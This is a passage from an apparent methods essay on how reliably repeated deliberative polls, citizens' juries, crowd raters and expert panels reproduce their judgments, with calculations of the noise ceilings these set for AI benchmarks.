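- Only 7% to 9% of the people whom the pollsters tried to interview took part in the events, in the seven polls with complete records.

The people who attended had policy opinions much like those of the interviewees who stayed at home. The two groups differed significantly on only 6% of questions, about as many as chance would produce. But people who are willing to spend a weekend on electricity policy might respond to arguments differently from people who aren't. If so, every poll would have repeated the same error.

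### The exception on deregulation

Support for competition between electricity companies fell in each of the first three polls, even though their booklets and experts had hardly mentioned deregulation, which was not yet a serious issue in Texas politics. Luskin and colleagues think the fall was a side effect of what participants had learned about other topics, so its apparent replication may not reflect deliberation about competition itself.

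By the time of the other five polls, deregulation had become a major issue and participants discussed it directly. Support rose in some of these polls and fell in others, and most of the changes were not significant. The paper doesn't give the individual figures, so it isn't clear how much of the variation was sampling error.

Anyone who had used the first three polls as an answer key would have marked a model wrong for predicting no change. The key would have been right about what happens when people deliberate on electricity without discussing deregulation, but probably not about what they think after discussing it. Repeating a poll with the same agenda can't show how much the results depend on that agenda.

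The Texas results may also apply less well to other topics. The organisers considered electricity ideal for deliberative polling because the public knew so little about it. People have firmer opinions on abortion and immigration, and would probably shift less. Small shifts are harder to distinguish from noise, so a series on either topic could well show lower correlations.

### Pairs of citizens' juries

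Some organisers hold juries in pairs, with the same witnesses and questions but different members. Comparing the two juries can't reveal the effects of what they share, such as the witnesses. The same limit applies when a second poll reuses the booklet.

As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, juries in Manchester and Coventry spent five days in February 2019 considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, and the same two facilitators led both. Jurors considered four uses of AI and chose between three systems for each:

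- **System A** was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully.
- **System B** was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation.
- **System C** was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

The juries voted similarly on three of the four uses. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system, C, for diagnosing strokes, and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. In criminal justice, 15 chose A, 13 chose B and 8 chose C.

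The fourth use was recruitment. In Manchester, six jurors chose each system. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 chose B, one chose A and three chose C. By an exact test, the probability of a split this unlikely is about 2% if jurors voted independently and the two juries had the same underlying preferences. But the juries differed more on recruitment than on the other three uses, and correcting for the four comparisons raises the figure to about 8%. Jurors who have spent a week talking to each other also don't vote independently. So the difference could be chance, or discussion could have drawn the Coventry jury towards B.

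Combining the juries hides this difference. Across both, 20 of 36 jurors chose B for recruitment, but that majority depends on Coventry. With only the Coventry jury, researchers would have had a clear answer key instead of the three-way tie they would have had with only the Manchester jury.

The agreement on the two medical uses is less impressive than it looks, because opinion was so one-sided that almost any two juries would have reached the same verdict. But in criminal justice, two jurors switching from A to B would have changed the most popular choice across both juries.

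*Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes another pair of juries, this time both from Greater Manchester. The jurors considered whether a National Health Service body should be allowed to link patients' records, without their names, for research and similar purposes. Seventeen members completed each three-day jury.

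The majorities of both juries agreed on all three main votes. Jury 1 approved the linked records by 17 to 0 and jury 2 by 13 to 4. Nine members of jury 1 and twelve of jury 2 wanted patients to choose whether to be included. When asked what form that choice should take, both juries preferred opt-out to opt-in, by 16 to 1 and 12 to 5.

Jury 2 was more cautious every time, but this doesn't necessarily mean its discussion was different. When opinion in the population is evenly divided, two randomly chosen groups of 17 can easily differ by four or five votes. Even the difference between 17–0 and 13–4 is not statistically significant. The same people cast all the votes, so a few cautious jurors could account for the whole pattern.

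Tully and colleagues also asked jurors, before and after the event, who should have access to the records. The table shows how many of the 17 said yes.

| Who wants access, and why | Jury 1: before → after | Jury 2: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 10 → 15 | 7 → 17 |
| NHS staff studying prescribing | 15 → 15 | 14 → 17 |
| University staff studying prescribing | 9 → 15 | 14 → 14 |
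| Local authorities planning care homes | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
| A private company comparing deaths after surgery for a hospital | 5 → 10 | 1 → 6 |
| An insurer setting premiums | 2 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
| A drug company considering new research | 7 → 12 | 5 → 10 |

How repeatable the juries look depends greatly on the measure. The correlation between their final votes is 0.94, but the correlation between their changes of opinion is only 0.09. Their final majorities match on five of the seven questions. (These are new calculations from the published counts.)

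The juries' final votes correlate well mainly because support varies so much between questions. Nearly everybody trusts NHS researchers with the records and almost nobody trusts insurers, so any two juries would put the organisations in roughly the same order. The changes in each jury's votes are much smaller than these differences, and a few jurors can alter them. For example, six members of jury 2 changed their minds about university staff, but three moved in each direction, so the total stayed at 14. In jury 1, seven moved in favour and one against.

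Both correlations are imprecise because they rest on only seven questions. The 95% interval is 0.66 to 0.99 for the final votes and −0.71 to 0.79 for the changes. In the Texas polls, by contrast, shifts correlated about as well as final opinions. A benchmark such as DeliberationBench, which uses deliberative polls as its standard, therefore needs a separate noise ceiling for each kind of result it scores.

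The juries' written reports also gave similar reasons, with public benefit as the main justification for access. This similarity is weaker evidence of agreement than the votes, because the same lead facilitator drafted both reports on a screen while the jurors suggested changes.

### Discussion groups as small replications

The randomly assigned discussion groups within a deliberative poll are a little like separate runs of the poll, except that they share the same booklet, experts and weekend.

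In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin and colleagues analysed 21 deliberative polls, with 372 groups in total and an average of 15 members per group. As described earlier, the groups showed no strong drift on average, but discussion could still have pushed different groups in opposite directions, which would produce noise.

Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of cases (a case is one group's opinion on one issue), and in most of the others they moved away from it. Members' opinions became more alike in 60% of cases. The average participant's opinion moved by 20 points out of 100, and the average group's mean moved by 9. However, even if discussion had no overall effect, individual changes of about 20 points would shift the mean of a 15-person group by about 5 points by chance.

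The published standard errors give a rough estimate of how often groups in the same poll moved together. If the groups had moved independently, the figure of 45% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The reported standard error is 2.7 points because it allows for similarities between groups that discussed the same issue. This implies a correlation of about 0.33 between the directions in which such groups moved. Two groups in the same poll would then have made the same kind of move, towards the nearer extreme or away from it, on about two-thirds of issues, compared with half by chance.

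A single group's result is a poor predictor of the next group's, even when both have the same experts and booklet. A deliberative poll reduces this problem by averaging over many groups. If moderators and group dynamics typically shift a group's result by 6 points in either direction, they would shift the overall result of a 16-group poll by only 6 / √16 = 1.5 points. A citizens' jury usually splits into small groups for some tasks, but its members also deliberate together, so the whole jury's result can shift by the full 6 points.

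Juries may also have larger group effects than deliberative polls to begin with. Luskin and colleagues note that deliberative polls don't ask participants to reach a decision together and that they collect opinions in confidential questionnaires. They argue that seeking consensus or voting by a show of hands encourages people to follow an emerging majority. If an early majority arises partly by chance, following it would turn a small difference between two juries into a large one. The English jury pairs voted privately, which should reduce this effect, although their members had already spent days discussing the issues together.

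The clearest evidence that groups influence their members comes from a much larger event. In June 2010, the non-profit AmericaSpeaks brought together nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities to discuss the federal budget deficit. Within each city, the organisers randomly assigned people to tables of about ten, with 339 tables across all the cities. Because the assignment was random, any tendency for tablemates to change their opinions in the same direction must have come from what happened at the table.

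On average, people became more conservative when they sat with more conservative tablemates and more liberal when they sat with more liberal ones. Tablemates also moved together on individual proposals, such as cutting defence spending or raising taxes on the rich, more than their general political outlook could explain. This second effect might come from arguments that happened to arise at one table, or from differences between moderators, since each table had its own.

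These effects didn't make liberals and conservatives more extreme, so a study that looked only for polarisation would have missed the influence of random seating on people's final opinions. The same patterns appeared in a 2007 event on health care in California. That replicates the finding that table assignment affects opinions, but because the topic was different, it can't show whether a second event on the budget would have reached the same conclusions as the first.

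Organisers can also build an experiment into a poll's schedule. In 2002, 133 people from New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns discussed the future of the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. Eight of the sixteen groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the other eight started with tax sharing (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*). Everyone answered the questionnaire again after the first session, when each half had discussed only one topic.

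If the formal sessions caused the change in opinion, people who had just discussed a topic should have moved further on it than people who hadn't. The sessions accounted for much of the overall change on only one of the two issues, so most of the change on the other must have come from other sources, such as the briefing materials or conversations at home before the event.

Comparing discussion groups misses any noise from these other sources, because they influence people before the groups meet. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation has larger effects on less familiar issues. If so, the share of the noise that this comparison misses will vary by topic.

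### Forums in several cities or countries

The AmericaSpeaks event resembled 19 simultaneous replications. In each city, between 100 and 500 participants discussed the same questions on the same day with the same reading material. The main analysis adjusts for differences between cities to isolate the effect of the tables, so it doesn't show how far the cities' conclusions differed. Organisers of similar events could publish each city's results with almost no extra work, and these would be much more useful for estimating a noise ceiling than one national average with a small standard error.

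In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on how AI chatbots should behave, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Such a forum can show whether countries reach similar conclusions. But with only one sample from each country, a gap between Brazil and Germany could reflect a lasting difference in values, chance in who took part, or something that happened in one country's discussions.

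Agreement between countries is easier to interpret than disagreement. If four populations with different languages and politics all favour the same rule, a second sample from one of them would probably favour it too. But the forum's background material could have biased all four in the same direction.

To separate national differences from noise, organisers would need at least two independent samples in some of the countries, ideally with separate experts. They could split a recruited sample, for example by holding two Brazilian forums of 200 people instead of one of 400. The average of the two would be about as precise as the single large forum, and the difference between them would show how much to trust one Brazilian result.

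A single event with participants from several countries is still one run. Two of the 21 polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed drew participants from all 27 countries then in the European Union. These two polls took place in 2007 and 2009 and covered different topics, so neither replicates the other.

### Online and in-person events

Many organisers now hold deliberations by video call. If the format changes the results, an online poll and an in-person poll are different processes, and researchers shouldn't treat one as a replication of the other.

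Five of the 21 polls were online. Luskin and colleagues found only trivial differences between online and in-person groups in their average drift towards extremes, uniformity or the views of advantaged members. This doesn't establish that the two formats lead to the same opinions. Two of the polls, both American and on foreign policy in 2003, are a promising pair for testing that. One had 340 people in person and the other had 245 online. But the analysis pools the groups from all the polls and doesn't compare these two polls' conclusions.

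A smaller comparison shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of the format. *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations* (Abukmail, Dennison and colleagues, 2025) studied three British juries on the use of personal risk information in cancer screening and referral. Two juries, of eight and seven members, met online, and the third, of nine, met in Cambridge. All three watched the same recorded presentations and questioned the experts by video.

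The researchers rated the final discussions, which had no facilitator, on six goals, such as engaging with other people's views and giving reasons for recommendations. They judged that the online juries achieved five of the goals very well and one somewhat, while the in-person jury achieved all six somewhat. One member of the in-person jury interrupted often and dominated the discussion, and the juror the group had chosen as coordinator couldn't prevent it.

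Because only one jury met in person, we can't tell whether meeting in person encouraged this behaviour or the jury happened to include a domineering member. The in-person jury also finished in one day, while the online juries had two. Abukmail and colleagues compared the quality of the discussions, not the verdicts, so their study can't show whether the format changed the recommendations. It does show how one person can affect a whole run with only nine participants.

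Online events can also use software in place of human moderators. In a 2021 American poll on climate and energy, an automated system moderated 104 video groups with 962 participants in total. The software limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted quiet participants to speak and groups to say when they were ready to move on. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions.

Automated moderation removes one source of variation, because every group has the same moderator. It could also make full replications much cheaper, since organisers wouldn't have to train and pay dozens of moderators for each new run. But if the software's rules favour some arguments, such as those that people can make in 45 seconds, that bias will recur in every group and replication. Organisers could test for this by giving randomly chosen groups a longer time limit or a human moderator and comparing their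 conclusions with those of the other groups.

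## Crowd judgments collected again

Crowd raters usually work alone, so no moderator or group discussion can make one run differ from the next. Collecting crowd labels again is also much cheaper than holding another deliberative poll. But few datasets include a second run of the same labelling task, and most estimates of crowd noise come from comparing raters within one run.

### What averaging leaves in

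If raters judge independently, the variance of a crowd's average rating from run to run is:

variance between runs = shared variance + individual variance / number of raters

Individual variance comes from differences between raters and from each rater's changing moods. Shared variance comes from anything that affects the whole crowd in one run. Suppose people rate a chatbot answer out of 10, with an individual variance of 4 and a shared variance of 0.25. The standard deviation of the average rating between runs is 0.81 points with 10 raters, 0.54 with 100 and 0.50 with 1,000, and adding more raters barely reduces it further.

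A crowd shares at least four things:

- **Platform.** People who sign up for paid online tasks differ from the general public, and two platforms may attract different kinds of people.
- **Instructions.** Every rater reads the same question, with the same examples and the same answer options.
- **Pay.** The rate can affect who accepts the task and how long they spend on each item.
- **Date.** A news story may change how everybody reads an item that week.

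The wording of a question can affect crowd judgments a good deal. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Participants could switch which of two actions they judged more moral when the researchers asked in a different but logically equivalent way. Asking 10,000 people one version would therefore give a very precise answer, but the other version might give the opposite answer with the same precision.

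Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, had a new crowd relabel 300 items from ten AI benchmarks, on topics such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the published label, and on 27% of items fewer than half did. In one item, the published label for a remark about an artist's work was "unsupportive", but most participants found the remark more supportive than not.

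These figures reflect more than noise. The procedure was different, because participants moved a slider for each answer option instead of picking one. Each item also had only about 24 raters, which gives a standard error of up to 10 points. On questions with three or more options, a label can be the most popular answer with less than half the votes. Still, a model that agreed perfectly with this new crowd would have lost many points on the published benchmarks.

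### Cross-replication reliability

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, developed a way to compare two separate collections of labels on the same items. Ordinary kappa measures agreement between raters in one collection. Their measure, *cross-kappa*, pairs each rating in one collection with each rating in the other:

cross-kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

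For categories, a pair of ratings scores 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it scores the squared difference. Observed disagreement is the average score over all pairs of ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average score over all pairs, regardless of item.

Suppose two crowds, each with two raters, label two chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Everyone calls the first answer safe. On the second answer, the first crowd is split and both raters in the second crowd say unsafe. Pairing each rater in one crowd with each rater in the other gives eight pairs of labels across the two answers. Two of those pairs disagree, so observed disagreement is 0.25. The first crowd said "safe" three times out of four and the second crowd twice out of four, so expected disagreement is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5. Cross-kappa is 1 − 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

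A low cross-kappa can mean that the two crowds see the items differently, or just that raters within each crowd disagree a lot with one another. To separate the two cases, Wong and colleagues divide cross-kappa by √(kappa within the first crowd × kappa within the second), which is Spearman's correction for attenuation applied to kappa. The result approximates the correlation that the two crowds' averages would have if each crowd had unlimited raters.

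They applied this to four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur labelled the same videos using the same platform and form. The table shows the five of the 31 emotions that the researchers chose as illustrations.

| Emotion | Kappa within Mexico City | Within Budapest | Within Kuala Lumpur | Corrected: Mexico City and Budapest | Corrected: Budapest and Kuala Lumpur | Corrected: Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur |
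|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.85 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

All three crowds largely agreed about love and sadness. The raters in Kuala Lumpur and those in Mexico City each agreed fairly well among themselves about contentment, but the two cities' labels were unrelated. If a researcher had only the Kuala Lumpur contentment labels and averaged many raters per video, a split-half test would show a noise ceiling close to 1. A model that perfectly predicted what people in Mexico City see would still score about zero against those labels.

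High agreement within a crowd is therefore weak evidence that another crowd would agree. Wong and colleagues point out that high agreement can come from a uniform group of raters, overly simple guidelines or even collusion. An organiser who sees a figure like the 0.75 for contemplation in Kuala Lumpur, against 0.05 and 0.12 elsewhere, should look for a local convention.

Low agreement within a crowd can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding similarities between crowds. Individual raters in Mexico City and Budapest hardly agreed about contemplation, but the corrected figure of 0.90 suggests that the two cities' averages would match closely with enough raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take roughly 100 raters per video. The corrected figure is shaky, however, because it comes from dividing one very small number by another, and the paper gives no confidence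 intervals.

As with the forums held in several countries, one collection per city isn't enough to separate lasting differences between populations from noise.

Collecting labels again can change AI scores even for a task as ordinary as naming what is in a photograph. Wong and colleagues describe a project that added new photographs to ImageNet, a widely used set of labelled images. The researchers matched the new images to the old ones by the proportion of raters who had accepted each label, but a broad range of models scored 11% to 14% lower on the new images. Another team later found a bias in the matching, which illustrates how hard it is to make a second collection equivalent to the first.

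### Lay crowds and fact-checkers

Developers can also compare a crowd's judgments with those of people they trust more. Wong and colleagues suggest having experts relabel a random subset of items, with at least two experts per item so that developers can also measure agreement between the experts.

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared lay and professional ratings of 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans rated articles from only the headline and opening sentence. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of lay raters correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other.

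This is impressive, since the lay raters did no research, but it doesn't quite make a crowd equal to another fact-checker. The crowd's score is a correlation with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than any one of them. If individual fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.60, the average of three has a reliability of 0.82, and a fourth fact-checker would correlate with it at about 0.70. A crowd at 0.60 falls short of that, and further short of the 0.90 a perfect model could reach.

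An AI model that agrees with fact-checkers as much as they agree with each other has matched a lay crowd reading headlines, at least on articles like these.

### When better outputs remove the signal

Reliability can also fall because the AI outputs people compare have improved. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied six collections of human judgments about synthetic speech. The older systems in these collections often produce audible defects, while the newest commercial ones rarely do.

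In the commercial collection, 15 listeners chose between two recordings of the same text by different systems. The researchers split the 15 into random halves and checked whether the majority in each half preferred the same recording. The halves agreed on only 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The same kind of test on a collection of older academic systems gave 81% agreement.

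Under the earlier formula for yes-or-no verdicts, a perfect model would agree with the majority verdict of half the commercial listeners on between 53% and 62% of pairs. On the older systems, the range is 81% to 89%. The ceiling against all 15 listeners is probably a little higher, because their majority verdict is more reliable than that of half the group.

The best of the standard automatic measures agreed with listeners on 52.8% of the commercial pairs. That is roughly as often as a second group of listeners did, though the figure alone would suggest complete failure. But a rule that always picked the longer recording scored 52.4%, so matching the crowd on these pairs is little evidence of good judgment.

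Asonitis and colleagues also report a much higher "human ceiling" of 76% for the commercial systems. This is how often individual listeners agreed with the majority on pairs where the crowd reached a clear majority. Selecting those pairs inflates the figure. If 15 people each toss a coin, and we keep only the rounds where at least 11 coins land the same way, the average coin will match the majority 76% of the time. The split-half result is the better guide because it tests the majority against votes that didn't help to produce it.

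The decline occurs because two crowds agree less often when listeners' preferences are more evenly split. If one recording has an obvious defect and 80% of people prefer the other, two crowds of 15 will reach the same verdict about 99% of the time. That falls to about 51% when both recordings are clean and only 52% of people prefer the first. With a split that close, finding the true majority with 95% confidence would take about 1,700 listeners per pair.

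Besides speech quality, the collections differ in their listeners, and the older one recorded quality ratings instead of a choice between two recordings. So the drop from 81% to 53% may not be due entirely to better systems. But the drop fits other results in the paper. When the researchers kept only the pairs in which both recordings were clean, the automatic measures' agreement with listeners fell towards chance in all six collections.

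People who compare chatbots could run into the same problem. Most raters will notice a dangerous mistake in one answer, but when both answers are accurate and polite, the choice may depend on small matters of taste. A noise ceiling measured on last year's models may therefore be too high for this year's, even with the same raters and instructions.

### Asking the same people again

Part of the individual noise comes from people answering the same question differently at different times. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether somebody should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas. Participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

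On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so these were not just small shifts around the midpoint. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. This measures how well a single round distinguishes people who disagree about the same dilemma, whereas a noise ceiling depends on how reliably a run distinguishes one question from another.

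To separate real changes of mind from wavering, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the participants a third time. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, which suggests wavering. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes, so most of the instability was probably occasion noise.

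Philosophers' dilemmas are an unusual test, so Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used decisions closer to those an AI system might have to make. In ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on details such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list. The larger of two studies repeated six scenarios twice in every session, and its analysis covers 52 people.

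People made their own usual choice more than 99% of the time on three uncontroversial scenarios, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Two answers by the same person to the same controversial scenario differed about one time in five, according to a new calculation from the published averages and spreads.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and their answers were less stable when their apparent priorities favoured the two patients almost equally. The true rate of instability may be higher than these figures, because the analysis excluded 30 of the 82 recruits for answering fewer than half the questions, and people who complete hundreds of similar questions may be unusually consistent.

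Boerstler and colleagues also trained simple statistical models on each person's answers from single sessions. Two models of the same person, trained on different sessions, made the same prediction for about 80% to 83% of possible pairs of patients. Models of different people agreed on 73% to 78%. For a simulated person who followed fixed rules perfectly, the figure was about 89%, so roughly 11 points of the disagreement came from having too little data in each session. A system that learns someone's moral preferences from one session may learn much that is specific to that session.

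How much this matters for a crowd depends on its size. On the most evenly divided kidney scenario, which split 53% to 47%, about 40% of the variance in answers came from people disagreeing with themselves. If five people answered it again, the share choosing the first patient would typically differ by about 14 points from their long-run average. With 1,000 people, the difference would be only about 1 point if their answers varied independently. Boerstler and colleagues didn't test whether the crowd's overall verdicts were stable, and something that affected everyone on the same day could still shift them.

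### Agreement on safety and preference labels

Journals have traditionally expected a kappa of at least 0.6 between raters. The data that developers use to judge chatbots often fall well below this. Wong and colleagues give typical values of 0.2 to 0.4 for the toxicity of online comments and 0.3 to 0.5 for people's preferences between two products. In the newer *CoVal* data on chatbot behaviour, individuals agreed with the crowd's criteria only a little over 60% of the time.

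*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fits statistical distributions to several datasets with many raters. These distributions can be used to estimate what a larger crowd would achieve. One dataset, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. Another contains 107,620 social media comments rated for toxicity by 17,280 people. A third, D3code, contains offensiveness ratings from people in 21 countries. In this kind of distribution, the kappa between two raters is 1 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of the fitted parameters. This gives 0.10 for DICES, 0.27 for the toxicity data and 0.10 for D3code.

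The Spearman–Brown formula, applied to these figures, gives the highest expected correlation between a model's predictions and the share of raters who chose a given label. The next table shows the results.

| Raters per item | Ceiling for toxic comments | Ceiling for chatbot safety (DICES) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

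These estimates are rough, because the researchers checked the fitted distributions only against how often people used each label overall. Even so, the usual three to five raters per item appear to be far too few for safety judgments like those in DICES. With five raters, even a model that predicted exactly what share of the public would call each conversation unsafe would reach a correlation of only 0.60. The estimates also assume that a second run would use the same pool of people and the same instructions, so the true ceilings are probably lower.

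### More items or more raters

A developer with money for 1,000 ratings can get one rating on each of 1,000 items or 100 ratings on each of ten. If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = variance between items / *N* + variance between raters / (*N* × *K*)

Here *N* is the number of items and *K* is the number of raters per item. The budget fixes *N* × *K*, so the second term stays the same while the first gets smaller as *N* grows. One rater per item is therefore best. If the variance is 1 between items and 4 between raters, 1,000 items with one rater each give a standard error of 0.07, and 100 items with ten raters each give 0.12.

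*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that, with a fixed budget, rating more documents once each gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. But one rating per item can't show how much raters disagree, so researchers need at least two ratings on some of the items to estimate a noise ceiling.

Pandita and colleagues, who work at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, reached a more complicated answer by simulation. They wanted to know how many ratings it takes to tell a perfect model from a slightly worse one. For each combination of *N* and *K*, the simulation worked as follows:

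1. A computer generated human ratings from a distribution fitted to one of five real sets of labels.
2. It generated answers for model A from exactly the same distribution.
3. It generated answers for model B after mixing some random noise into that distribution.
4. It scored both models against the human ratings and recorded the difference.
5. It repeated this 1,000 times, and did the same for two models that were equally good. The comparison counted as reliable if equally good models would produce such a large difference less than 5% of the time.

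The table shows the smallest budget that worked when noise made up 30% of model B's distribution, with the best number of raters per item in brackets. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the crowd's. *Total variation*, the distance measure described earlier, compares the full split of answers.

| Labels | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
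| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

The best split depends on the measure. Suppose 80% of people call an answer safe. Model A says "safe" 80% of the time, and model B, with its added noise, says it 71% of the time. With one human rating and one answer from each model, A matches the human 68% of the time and B 63%, so their accuracy differs. With 100 of each, the most common answer is "safe" for the crowd and both models, so A and B get the same score despite B's noise. Total variation, in contrast, separates the models better with more ratings, because A's distance from the crowd shrinks to zero and B's does not.

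Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority vote and more raters when the goal is to capture the range of opinion. They say that reliable results often require more than ten raters per item, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. A companion study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible.

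The principle is sound, but the exact numbers are less reliable. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers only eight comments, and 250 ratings with 240 raters covers a single tweet. The simulation can work with so few items because model B has the same proportion of noise on every item. Real models may be good at most topics and bad at a few, and eight comments would probably miss the bad ones. The distributions fitted to the job tweets also give every tweet almost the same mix of answers, which is unlikely to be true of real tweets. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or check their recommendations by collecting new data.

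The simulation also treats every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, each rater usually judges many items, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for this by resampling real raters together with their ratings. For the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The best number of raters also rose for some measures. When the difference between the models was smaller, accuracy failed to separate them on DICES even with 50,000 ratings, although 25,000 had seemed enough when raters' identities were ignored.

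Splitting the budget between separate collections will reduce the noise that a whole crowd shares, while adding items or raters will not. In the example with a shared variance of 0.25, one crowd of 100 raters gives a standard deviation of 0.54 points between runs. Two crowds of 50, recruited on different platforms in different months with independently written instructions, would reduce this to 0.41 if each crowd's shared error were independent of the other's. That is lower than a single crowd of 1,000 would give, and the difference between the two crowds' results would also give the developer a first estimate of the shared noise.

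## Expert panels convened in parallel

Expert panels usually have far fewer members than a crowd, so one unusual member can influence the result more. The members also discuss their answers, so their errors may not be independent. But medical researchers have convened several panels at the same time and given them the same questions, which hardly anyone has done with deliberative polls.

### Three panels for each operation

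Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, tested the RAND/UCLA method, in which panel members rate patient scenarios from 1 to 9. They convened three panels of nine experts from several disciplines for coronary revascularization (restoring blood flow to the heart, for example by bypass surgery) and three more for hysterectomy (removing the womb). They drew the members by stratified random sampling from the specialty societies' nominees, so the panels for each procedure should have differed only in who was picked and how their discussions went.

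Each panel rated the same scenarios independently. The researchers then turned the ratings into yes-or-no verdicts on whether the procedure was inappropriate, to measure overuse, and whether it was necessary, to measure underuse. They didn't assess necessity for hysterectomy.

| Verdict | Agreement between two panels | Three-way kappa | Share of scenarios with this verdict | Chance that a second panel repeats it |
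|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 | 5–6% | 55% |
| Heart procedure necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 | 34% | 89% |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 | 36% | 69% |

The last two columns are new calculations from the published agreement and kappa, assuming that each verdict applied to fewer than half of the scenarios.

The first row pairs excellent agreement (95%) with a mediocre kappa (0.52) because the panels rarely called a heart procedure inappropriate. Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios and each panel calls 55 inappropriate. If both panels picked their 55 at random, they would still agree on about 896 scenarios, nearly all of them ones that neither had picked. At the real panels' 95% agreement rate, they would agree on about 950, including about 920 that neither panel called inappropriate and only 30 that both did. So when one panel called a procedure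 inappropriate, a second panel agreed only a little more than half the time.

The panels agreed slightly less often about which heart procedures were necessary, but kappa was much higher because that verdict was common enough that two panels picking at random would have agreed on only 55% of scenarios.

The hysterectomy panels have almost the same kappa as the panels in the first row, but they disagreed on about 23% of scenarios, more than four times the first row's rate. Kappa alone can't distinguish occasional disagreement about a rare verdict from frequent disagreement about a common one, so it helps if researchers also publish the counts.

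Percentage agreement can be a misleading way to grade an AI system when one verdict is rare. A model that never called a heart procedure inappropriate would agree with a panel on about 94.5% of scenarios, almost reaching the ceiling of 95% to 97% that the earlier formula for yes-or-no verdicts gives for a perfect model. Correlation distinguishes the two models much better. A model that correctly estimated how likely panels were to give each verdict would correlate with one panel's verdicts at about √0.52, or 0.72, while the answers of a model that never says "inappropriate" don't vary and so contain no information.

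Agreement in the three hysterectomy comparisons was 88%, 70% and 74%, so one panel disagreed with the other two more often than those two disagreed with each other. Because each verdict was yes or no, either all three panels agreed on a scenario or one dissented. The published figures therefore imply that all three agreed on 66% of scenarios, one panel dissented alone on 22%, and the other two dissented alone on 8% and 4%. If the researchers had convened only the two similar panels, they would have reported 88% agreement and had no reason to suspect that a third panel would differ so much.

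### Applying the verdicts to patients

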